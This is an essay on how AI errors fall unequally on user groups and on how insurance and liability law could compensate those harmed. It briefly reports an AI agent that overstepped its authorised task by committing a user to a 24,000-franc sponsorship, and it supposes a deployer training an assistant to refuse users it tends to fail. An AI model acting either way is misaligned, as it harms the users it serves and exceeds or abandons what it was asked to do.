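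Eidelson is more concerned about "patterned inequality", in which disadvantages follow a socially important trait such as race. Employers start to treat the trait as a sign of low skill. People who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire skills, which makes the stereotype more accurate. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks concentrate the damage, and stigma makes other people less willing to help. Hardly any of this could happen to people born in early March, because they live among everyone else and most of their relatives have other birthdays.

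Even accurate predictions can maintain such a pattern, because they favour people who have had better opportunities. Errors usually make it worse. Disadvantaged people who would do well tend to have less in common with past high performers, so a model is more likely to overlook them.

Eidelson's objection concerns the effect on society, so it doesn't give each dialect speaker an extra complaint. Individuals get help because helping them changes the pattern. The objection would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently, but it supports helping people only if the help works. If a bank relaxes its lending rules, for example, many of its new Black borrowers may end up in foreclosure, which could make the pattern worse.

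If a deployer can repair the service for only one of the two groups, and the cost and saving would be the same for either, it should therefore choose the dialect speakers. That choice could change if rival services work well for dialect speakers but every service fails people born in March. Jain and colleagues likewise put the severity of an exclusion ahead of the legitimacy of its criteria. None of these writers says how much larger the saving for people born in March would have to be to outweigh the social benefit of helping the dialect speakers.

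### Can a higher error rate be justified?

Kuppler and colleagues would give people born in March more protection than Eidelson would. They accept that people may deserve or need different amounts of a resource, such as training for the unemployed. But they argue that everyone should have the same chance of an error in deciding that amount. They see no trait that could justify a higher error rate, whether or not the law protects it, and give education as an example. They reason that an unequal distribution needs a justification that everyone has good reason to accept, and they don't think anyone can provide one for distributing errors unequally.

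It is hard to think of anyone who deserves more errors, but cost can also justify a difference in error rates. Suppose the deployer can cut the 5,000 users' error rate from 4% to 1% for 100,000 dollars a year, which saves them 750,000 dollars. Removing the remaining errors would cost 5 million dollars and save them another 250,000 dollars. If all users shared that cost equally, each would pay 50 dollars more. That equals the expected loss each of the 5,000 would avoid, so even they would have little reason to want the change. By the paper's standard, everyone has good reason to accept the remaining inequality.

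Serving people with severe speech disorders may involve costs like these, though the comparison would be very different if each error endangered a life. The principle is more convincing as a burden of proof, meaning that a deployer that leaves one group with more errors should have to show what it would cost to reduce them.

A system can also be equally accurate for two groups but harm them unequally. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that such a system, used in medicine, could leave sick people in one group untreated and give healthy people in the other treatment they don't need.

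### Equalising error rates by making more errors

Their main objection concerns "levelling down", which means achieving equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone. In pattern B, a deployer could close the gap by making the service fail 4% of the time for everyone.

| Version of the service | Error rate for the 5,000 | Error rate for the other 95,000 | Gap | Errors a year | Total loss |
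|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern B | 4% | 0% | 4 points | 2,000 | 1 million dollars |
| Worse for the 95,000 | 4% | 4% | 0 | 40,000 | 20 million dollars |
| Better for the 5,000 | 2% | 0% | 2 points | 1,000 | 0.5 million dollars |
| Better for the 5,000, worse for the 95,000 | 2% | 2% | 0 | 20,000 | 10 million dollars |

Anyone who looked only at the gap would prefer the service that loses 20 million dollars to the one that loses half a million. Kuppler and colleagues describe this objection when they discuss resources, but they still adopt strict equality for errors.

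Fairness software can do something similar on a smaller scale. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each case, the software narrowed the gap between groups partly by reducing performance for the group that had been doing better.

They explain the reason with a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Moving Black patients the system is unsure about from "low risk" to "high risk" catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some point, moving more of them reduces accuracy too much. The system can still close the rest of the gap with little loss of accuracy by moving white patients it is unsure about to "low risk", but this finds no more cancer in Black patients and misses more in white ones. Publishing only the gap conceals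 this, so a deployer should also publish the rate of missed cancers for each group.

Levelling down can also be an insult. When courts ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. White residents lost their pools too, but the closures insulted Black residents by showing that the city would rather have no pools than let them share.

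Withholding something from everyone is easier to defend as a temporary form of pressure. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's law on same-sex marriage was in dispute. Developers could similarly hold back a system until it works acceptably for every group. Suppose again that the service is worth 100 dollars a year to each user before errors. A month's delay would cost the other 95,000 users about 790,000 dollars together. If it led to a repair that nobody would otherwise make, the 5,000 would together save a million dollars every year. Without the repair, the delay would be little better than closing the pools.

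### Improving the service for the worst-served group

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the goal of equality with a minimum standard for every group. A deployer could then not make the service worse for one group unless doing so were necessary to improve it for another.

They tried this on census data, with a model that predicts high income more often for men than for women. Using a separate cut-off for each sex, they raised the share of women predicted to have a high income to the men's level, without changing the men's results. This reduced overall accuracy more than the usual equalising method did. When they raised the women's share only as far as the usual method does, still without changing the men's results, accuracy was higher than with that method. These results come from the training data, and they warn that results on new data would be noisier.

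Making more positive predictions doesn't necessarily mean making more correct ones. If a lender used such cut-offs, some of the extra borrowers would default, which is the danger in Eidelson's foreclosure example. Separate cut-offs also treat people differently because of their sex, so they could raise legal objections like those to pricing pensions by sex.

Improving results for one group sometimes moves errors to others. Suppose training the model on more dialect text cuts the dialect speakers' error rate from 4% to 1% but raises everyone else's from zero to 0.1%. Total errors fall from 2,000 to 1,450. A dialect speaker's expected loss falls from 200 dollars to 50, while every other user's rises from zero to 5 dollars. That seems fair, since the other 95,000 users had no special claim to a model that made no errors for them but more errors for dialect speakers.

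The choice is harder if everyone else's error rate rises to 0.3%. The system would then make 3,350 errors, and total losses would increase by 675,000 dollars. Each dialect speaker would still save 150 dollars, while each other user would lose 15. Someone who cares most about the largest individual burden may accept this. Patterned inequality strengthens the case for accepting it if the 5,000 are dialect speakers, but not if they merely share a range of birthdays.

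A minimum standard also can't protect people born in March unless somebody thinks of checking birthdays.

### Randomising decisions

When there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, recommend a lottery. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who thinks that a slightly weaker claim shouldn't leave a person with no chance at all. In a weighted lottery, someone whose claim has strength *c<sub>i</sub>* wins a single draw with probability:

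$$w_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Suppose three job applicants have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If five employers rank them the same way, all five will make an offer to the first. If each employer instead holds its own lottery weighted by these claims, the third applicant has a 67% chance of at least one offer, but the average claim of the person chosen falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

An employer might reasonably reject that tradeoff if its scores were exact, but Jain and colleagues argue that scores rarely are. In one census dataset, 95% of people had the same recorded features as at least one high earner and at least one low earner. A ranking based on those features will be wrong about many people, and it is unfair for the same people to bear the mistakes every time.

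Randomising between equally good models may not reduce accuracy. In an example from Creel and Hellman, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, none shortlists Juan. If ten employers each choose between the models at random, the chance that none shortlists him is about one in 1,000, and the same is true of Alice. This works only if each employer's choice is drawn separately. If a screening company drew once and sold the result to all ten employers, either Juan or Alice would still miss every shortlist.

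The same method can spread risk in the running example. Suppose one model fails the 5,000 people born in early March, and another, equally accurate overall, fails 5,000 people born in September. Choosing between the models at random for each request still produces 2,000 errors, but spreads them across 10,000 people, each with an expected loss of 100 dollars. The September group can fairly say that they did nothing to deserve this, but the same is true of the March group, and neither has a better claim to escape the errors altogether.

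But if the deployer knows who is at risk, it shouldn't randomise, because it can send requests from people born in March to the second model and all other requests to the first, which leaves no errors. Randomising therefore makes most sense in pattern C. It does little for dialect speakers if every available model fails them.

Many people also dislike leaving decisions to chance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites 2024 research that found a strong aversion to it among users of automated decisions. Their objection is reasonable when there is enough for everyone, because someone who qualifies for a benefit should get the money without having to win a lottery.

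### Keeping other systems and a human route

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain and colleagues argue that variety among companies and models is valuable only if it leads to different results. Even a single algorithm would do less damage if it excluded a different 1% of people each year instead of the same 1%, because those it excluded would have other chances later.

A fallback can be useful even if it is less accurate on average. Suppose a second system gets 0.3% of all requests wrong, whoever makes them. If the 5,000 people born in March switched to it, they would have 150 errors a year instead of 2,000, and nobody else would have more. Forcing people to use different systems is less attractive. If a regulator assigned half of all users to the second system at random, total errors would rise to 2,500, and 1,425 of them would affect people who previously had none.

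Letting people choose avoids that problem, but they need to know which system works for them, and job applicants rarely get a choice. Variety doesn't always help applicants either. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of matching markets in which sharing a model helped applicants find suitable matches, though it also made outcomes more variable for those at high risk.

A deployer can also run two models on every request and have a person check the answers when they disagree. If one model fails people born in March and the other fails people born in September, they will disagree on 4,000 requests a year. At 5 dollars a check, the deployer could correct every error for 20,000 dollars plus the cost of running the second model, even if nobody had noticed the link to birthdays. But this method would miss any request that both models got wrong in the same way, so it may help speakers of a rare dialect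 less.

Human reviewers have their own patterns of error. A reviewer who takes dialect as a sign of poor education may confirm the model's mistake, much as the managers Hellman describes underrated women. The deployer should measure the reviewers' error rates by group too. Creel and Hellman regard a human check as just a second way of classifying people, which helps to the extent that it fails different people than the model does.

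Appeals to a human don't help people who don't know the system has failed them, such as job applicants who receive a standard rejection. Employers could reach some of them by having a person review a random sample of rejections. If ten employers each reviewed a tenth of their rejections, an applicant rejected by all ten systems would have a 65% chance of having at least one application reviewed by a person.

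## Pooling the losses through liability insurance

Even with better models, fallback systems and human reviewers, some errors will cost users money. A deployer can buy liability insurance, which pays what a company owes to people it has harmed. All 100,000 users then share the losses through the price of the service, without joining a risk pool themselves.

### How a claim becomes a charge on every user

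Suppose a user loses 500 dollars to an error and claims the money from the deployer. If the deployer is liable and its policy covers the error, its insurer pays. A reinsurer, which insures insurers, takes over once the year's claims pass an agreed total. Both companies recover their costs from premiums, and the deployer usually passes its premium on to its customers.

If users claim for all 2,000 errors, the insurer pays out 1 million dollars, and each user's yearly price rises by 10 dollars plus a share of the insurer's expenses. In pattern B, this flat contribution amounts to risk solidarity, although nobody asked the 95,000 low-risk users whether they agreed to it.

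But the price reflects only the claims that users make and the insurer covers. If users claim for one error in ten, the insurer pays 100,000 dollars, the price rises by 1 dollar, and the victims bear the other 900,000 dollars. Each of the 5,000 people at risk in pattern B still has an expected loss of 180 dollars a year.

One in ten may be too high for small losses. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) explains why people harmed by AI legal advice rarely sue. Providers' terms of service often waive liability, proving what went wrong takes costly technical evidence, and a start-up may not have the money to pay. People who use an AI adviser because they can't afford a lawyer also can't afford one to sue the provider. LawAI, a research institute, argues that companies that don't expect to be held liable have no reason to buy insurance, and that forcing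 them to buy it would produce premiums that no longer track the risk.

A large deployer doesn't need insurance for routine errors, because it can predict their yearly total and budget for it. Its policy may also have a deductible, the part of each claim that the deployer pays itself. With a deductible of 10,000 dollars, the insurer would pay for none of these errors. Insurance matters most to users when the claims could bankrupt the deployer. If a start-up with 300,000 dollars owes its users 1 million, they will get 30 cents on the dollar unless an insurer pays the rest.

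A deployer can't count on recovering its losses from the developer. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A deployer that pays $150,000 a year for a model could therefore recover at most $150,000 of a $1 million loss. Allen concludes that small deployers and consumers bear much of the remaining risk.

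### Cover and exclusions in late 2026

American insurers are preparing to stop covering AI under their general business policies. In January 2026, ISO, the company that drafts much of the industry's standard wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI. According to Allen, more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Some insurers may not use the exclusions even after approval. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to.

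Some AI exclusions are very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley's clause removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a deployer could lose its cover because the claimant's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh wants a more nuanced approach.

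Most insurers have taken no position on AI losses. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND read insurers' regulatory filings for a study published in September 2026, and found that this silence keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). Policyholders can lose coverage disputes, as Meta did in February 2026, when a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of its insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

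It can even be unclear which policy a claim belongs under. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that sets out four kinds of AI loss, including a defective output that harms a third party. The report states that each kind involves different policies but doesn't specify which. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, tried to match losses to policies across the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some insurers specialise in models that lose accuracy and others in invented answers or deepfakes. They relied mostly on insurers' public statements, and warn that a stricter reading of the contracts would show much less cover.

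A small market for dedicated AI policies has grown up alongside the exclusions. Allen describes these examples:

| Insurer | What the cover is for | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer agree the threshold in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented or inaccurate answers, regulatory violations | Up to 25 million dollars |
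| AIUC | AI agents | Up to 50 million dollars, with certification and quarterly tests |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium and large companies |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of data rights, violations of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own models |

A policy that pays when average performance falls may do nothing for a small group. Suppose the deployer in pattern B buys insurance that pays when the overall error rate exceeds 0.3%. The 5,000 users make 5% of the requests, so their error rate could rise from 4% to 6% before the insurer owed anything. Even then, the money would go to the deployer unless the contract required the deployer to compensate users. The insurer could fix the first problem by setting a separate threshold for the group, if someone has identified the group.

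Insurers also have little data on the losses they would cover. Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. Of these, 599 incidents concerned misinformation or deepfakes and 150 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models, leaving 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else. Sellers (2026) observes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies deploying AI barely appear in these data. Their systems could still fail often, since an ordinary 500-dollar error seldom makes the news or reaches a court. All 2,000 errors in the running example could be missing from both databases.

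The losses that do become public vary enormously. Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave him wrong information, while Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of 1.5 billion US dollars. An insurer could learn almost nothing about next year's claims by averaging such figures.

Demand is uncertain too. Allen cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in which more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, expects harder conversations once buyers have to find the money in their budgets.

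### Why one faulty model breaks the pool

Pooling works when losses are independent, and a shared AI model can make them arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies to different deployers. The yearly loss on each policy has a standard deviation of *s*, and the losses on any two policies have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. To find the variance of the total, the insurer adds *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

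$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average loss})=s^2\left[\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r\right]$$

The first term shrinks as the insurer sells more policies, but the second approaches *r*. The standard deviation of the average therefore never falls below *s* times the square root of *r*.

| Policies | Standard deviation of the average loss if losses are independent | With a correlation of 0.01 |
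|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 *s* | 0.14 *s* |
| 10,000 | 0.01 *s* | 0.10 *s* |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 *s* | 0.10 *s* |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between policies' losses makes the average loss over 10,000 policies ten times as variable as it would be if the losses were independent. Those 10,000 policies give the insurer only as much stability as 99 independent ones.

The standard deviation also understates the danger, because a rare shared failure can produce a correlation this small. Suppose 10,000 deployers use the same model. In an ordinary year, each has an expected loss of 100,000 dollars. Once in a hundred years, a faulty update raises this to 1.1 million for all of them. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for this kind of shock. If *q* is its yearly probability and *d* is the increase in each deployer's expected loss, the variance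 of the average approaches:

$$q(1-q)\,d^2$$

With *q* at 1% and *d* at 1 million dollars, the standard deviation is about 99,500 dollars. If *s* is 1 million, that matches a correlation of about 0.01. The insurer would pay about 1 billion dollars in claims in an ordinary year and 11 billion in a bad one. Premiums equal to the long-run average loss would bring in 1.1 billion a year, so the insurer would need 99 ordinary years to save enough for one bad year.

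Reinsurers usually handle large losses by combining risks from different places, since a storm in Florida doesn't cause an earthquake in Japan. But Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at once. The developer might not be able to pay for these losses either. Allen cites press reports that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025.

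Losses can be concentrated on a few users without being correlated across policies. If every service steadily fails the same dialect speakers 4% of the time, insurers can predict the yearly cost and charge for it. Pooling fails when nobody can predict whether or when losses will occur and those losses hit most deployers at once.

Discovering an old flaw could have that effect. Romanosky and Robinson describe a "legal shock", in which a ruling exposes many companies to claims for something they have long been doing. Suppose 200 deployers have had pattern C for five years, each costing its users $1 million a year, and almost nobody has claimed. A researcher then identifies the trait, and a court holds the deployers liable. They could face $1 billion in claims within months. Some policies, including Testudo's, cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so an insurer could exclude the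 flaw at the next renewal and leave later claims uncovered.

### Private cover for ordinary errors, shared cover for shocks

Several proposals from 2026 would separate ordinary errors from failures of a whole model. The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear power insurable in the United States. Each plant operator carries private insurance, the industry covers losses beyond that through charges collected after an accident, and the government backs both. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurance specialists and researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines a version for AI in which private insurance would pay roughly the first 500 million dollars of losses and an industry pool would pay tens of billions of dollars beyond that.

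In the example above, private insurers would pay 500 million dollars of the 11 billion, and the pool would pay the other 10.5 billion. The report also considers a disaster with 100 billion dollars in direct losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. If the pool held 20 billion, taxpayers would have to cover almost 80 billion.

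Allen supports the layered design but would introduce it only after collecting better data on losses. He also wants the law to define in advance what counts as a catastrophe. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that if they are right, the government backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But even a backstop that never pays out could increase losses, because developers may take less care if they know the government will cover the worst ones. Allen himself cites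 evidence that the American backstop for terrorism insurance created moral hazard.

A backstop of this kind would leave out small groups that every service fails. If one model fails 5,000 people at each of 50 deployers, and each group loses $1 million a year, the total is $50 million, a tenth of what private insurers would pay before the pool contributed. These users would depend on ordinary private cover, to which insurers are adding exclusions.

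Allen's other recommendations could help such users more, depending on the details:

- **An incident database.** Companies would report AI failures anonymously to a federal agency, much as pilots report near misses, and would have to report severe ones in areas such as health care. Insurers could use the data to set premiums. But unless reports record which kinds of user a failure affected, and how often, the database won't reveal concentration.
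- **A review of exclusions.** Federal and state officials would recommend limits on the wording, map what businesses can't insure, and make insurers declare whether each line of cover includes AI. A clear declaration would at least tell deployers what they need to buy elsewhere, though it could prompt some insurers to exclude AI sooner.
- **Licensed verifiers.** Independent organisations would test AI systems against a standard, and systems that passed would gain some legal protection. Under a bill in Ohio, a harmed person could overcome that protection only by proving serious wrongdoing, such as intentional misconduct or hiding a known risk. If the standard tested only average error rates, the service in pattern B could pass, and its 5,000 victims would find it harder to claim.

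The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would shop around for lenient verifiers, as banks did for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that states would license the verifiers and ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they test. These rules would help, but a verifier that the developer chooses and pays would still want to be hired again. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, also funded Allen's paper.

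### Premiums based on system logs

Xu and colleagues would set premiums using the log of what an AI agent does, such as reading a file or deleting a database. They calculate the expected claim for each task from the log, the customer and the contract:

$$L=p\,v\,(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\max(S-D,0),\,C)\big]$$

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *S* is the loss if one occurs, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the most the insurer will pay. The customer bears a share *ρ* of what remains, and *v* reduces the expected claim when it is unclear that the agent caused the loss. For example, with a 2% chance of losing 50,000 dollars, a deductible of 5,000, a limit of 30,000, a customer's share of 10% and a *v* of 0.8, the expected claim is 432 dollars. If the loss were 500 dollars, the expected claim would be zero because the loss is below the deductible.

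In a simulated set of 25,000 tasks, pricing this way cut the average pricing error from 17,700 dollars to 569. Under a flat price for each product, customers with little at stake overpaid by 17,000 to 20,000 dollars per task, while some financial companies received a subsidy of up to 55,000. The researchers' own rules generated these losses, which makes the results less impressive. On real logs from coding agents, their risk score identified the more dangerous of two runs only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

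Insurers can also use logs to prevent losses. The paper's rule is to intervene when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of intervening. In pattern B, a 5-dollar check on a request from someone with the trait prevents an expected loss of 20 dollars, so it is worth making. But if users claim for only one error in ten, the expected saving in claims is 2 dollars, and an insurer following the rule would skip the check. However detailed the logs were, the rule would not count unclaimed losses.

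The method also leaves out general-purpose assistants, because estimating the risk requires many comparable tasks with limited permissions. The method can't diversify away the risk that the underlying model fails, and Xu and colleagues accept that handling such a failure would require payment limits, reinsurance, exclusions or public support.

### Cover for AI legal advice

Amir and colleagues propose insurance that would pay preset amounts to users who receive bad legal advice. Insurers would monitor each service and base premiums and deductibles on its performance. Users could get compensation without a lawsuit.

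Their example is Joe, who wants a 50-dollar refund from an airline. A lawyer would cost 500 dollars and an AI adviser 10, so the adviser makes the claim worth pursuing. But if the adviser invents a precedent, a court may penalise Joe for using it. Suppose one user in 1,000 faces a 10,000-dollar penalty. Insuring everyone would add about 10 dollars to the fee, and Joe could still come out ahead. If the penalty hit one user in 200, insurance would add 50 dollars and bring the fee to 60, which is more than the refund.

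Preset payments would leave some users undercompensated, and money can't fully make up for a parent losing custody of a child because of bad advice. Users who don't realise that bad advice lost them a case won't claim. If insurers can choose which services to cover, people who use the worst ones may have no protection.

### Repairing the service or refusing the users

Insurers have reasons to make AI safer. LawAI notes that reducing risks lets them attract customers with lower premiums, and that they benefit directly from fewer losses after they sell a policy. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful. Their study of cyber insurance, which Allen cites, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and set shallow security requirements.

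A premium that does depend on errors could help or harm the 5,000 people in pattern B. Suppose the deployer makes 20 dollars a year in profit per user before the cost of errors, users claim for every error, and the premium equals the expected claims.

| What the deployer does | Premium | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 dollars | none | 1,000,000 dollars |
| Checks every request from the 5,000 | 0 | 250,000 dollars for checks | 250,000 dollars |
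| Refuses to serve the 5,000 | 0 | 100,000 dollars in lost profit | 100,000 dollars |

Checking is much better than doing nothing, but refusing is cheaper still. Checking requests costs 50 dollars a year for each of these users, so the deployer will prefer refusal whenever it earns less than that from each of them. But if the service is worth 100 dollars a year to each user, refusal costs them 500,000 dollars in total to save the deployer 250,000 dollars of checks.

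A deployer can turn people away without openly banning them. It might drop support for a dialect, or train an assistant to decline questions from the users it tends to fail. A refusal rarely leads to an insurance claim, so the deployer's error record would improve and its premium would fall.

Insurers could remove the reward for turning users away by continuing to charge for them. They would fix the list of users at the start of the year and charge for anyone the deployer later refused as if that person were still making errors at the group's last measured rate. In the example, refusing the 5,000 would then cost 1.1 million dollars, while checking would still cost 250,000. Regulators would have to require this of all insurers, because otherwise a competitor could offer a lower premium to a deployer that had dropped its riskiest users.

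Another option is to pay deployers for serving the group, as some countries' health insurance systems compensate insurers that take on sicker members. Each deployer would contribute 10 dollars per user to a common fund and receive 200 dollars for each user with the trait. The payment would be the same whether or not errors occurred, so a deployer that spent 50 dollars on checks could keep the other 150. A deployer that refused these users would give up that money. But the scheme requires a trait that someone can verify, and deployers would have a motive to exaggerate how many of their users have it.

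Neither rule works in pattern C, where nobody can list the people at risk. A deployer can still lower its premium by dropping any user who files a claim, because past victims are the most likely to suffer further errors. Regulators should therefore ban deployers from closing accounts or raising prices because of an honest claim. The ban would also make users less afraid to report errors, which would give insurers a more accurate record for setting premiums.

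Insurers shouldn't be able to get around these rules by excluding dialect speakers or people with speech disorders from a deployer's cover. But if a triage system misses emergencies in a certain group and nobody can yet fix it, the deployer should stop using it for those patients and send them to a nurse or doctor. The rules could allow this without raising the premium, as long as the deployer provides the alternative at no extra charge.

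## Setting up compensation for the people harmed

Liability insurance pays a user only if the deployer is liable to that user, and current law makes deployers liable for few of the errors in the running example. There are at least five ways to compensate someone who has lost 500 dollars, and they differ in what that person must prove and who pays.

| Route | What the user must show | Who pays | A purely financial loss of 500 dollars |
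|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the loss | The careless company | Often excluded, and too small to sue over |
| Product liability | A defect and the harm it caused | Mainly the manufacturer | Outside the EU's rules |
| Discrimination claim | Worse treatment or worse results for a protected group | Usually the employer, lender or landlord | Possible, if the trait has legal protection |
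| No-fault fund | A loss of a listed kind | Everyone who contributes | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Automatic payment | Nothing | The deployer | Possible, if somebody detects the error |

The outcome of a negligence claim depends heavily on the pattern. In pattern A, a deployer that tests thoroughly and still gets one request in 500 wrong probably isn't careless, so its users bear their losses. In pattern B, a deployer that has measured the 4% error rate and done nothing about it looks careless. In pattern C, the court would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have searched for the hidden group. Many common-law courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence unless the company had taken on a special responsibility towards the person.

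Carelessness is harder to prove when an AI agent is involved. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Neither a user nor a developer can predict such a step, so it is hard to call the loss foreseeable. Some scholars think it is enough that this general kind of failure was foreseeable, but Yao objects that this doesn't settle how to divide the fault. Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find where it departed from the authorised task. California's AB 316 already stops developers and deployers from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. But someone in pattern B needs to prove that the same thing keeps happening to similar users, and a log of one user's session can't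 show that.

Discrimination law can cover purely financial losses, but only for protected traits. Dialect speakers may have a claim if their dialect is closely tied to race or national origin, but people born in early March have none. The American doctrine of disparate impact, which applies in employment, housing and lending, doesn't require claimants to prove intent. They must show that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and the company must then show that it needs the practice. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which Hilbert discusses, a federal court let a rejected applicant's claim go ahead against the supplier of the screening software.

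### European law in December 2026

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they took every care. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these stricter rules into national law. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December).

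Some countries will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

The directive does little for the users in the running example, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It covers financial loss only when that loss results from one of these harms. A user may therefore have a claim if an AI agent deletes the family photographs, but has to rely on the contract or other national law if the agent pays the wrong bill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell an agent under their own brand, and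 notes that JPMorgan leaves its agent's losses with the customer.

The directive is much more useful to a patient whose injury worsens because a triage system missed it. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the specific needs of the group it is meant for. If a company sells a voice-operated alarm to people with speech disorders and the alarm can't understand them, a low average error rate shouldn't keep the alarm from being found defective. A claimant with a plausible case can require the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include error rates by group. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it can't exclude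 its liability in its terms of service.

A defence that matters a great deal for pattern C lets manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A company that never looked for a discoverable defect can't use this defence. Countries may depart from it, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep excluding it. Time limits can also defeat claims by people in hidden groups. Claimants have three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable company, but their right to claim generally ends after ten years even if nobody has noticed the pattern by then.

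In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have lightened the demands for evidence on claimants, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts that the Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025.

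Some politicians want the withdrawn liability proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who heads the EU's technology policy, has also said the act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the act. But fines don't compensate the people harmed, so the act doesn't replace what the proposal would have given claimants.

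### The American position

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also thinks existing law would work better. But courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the company using the model must pay, or how careful a developer has to be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

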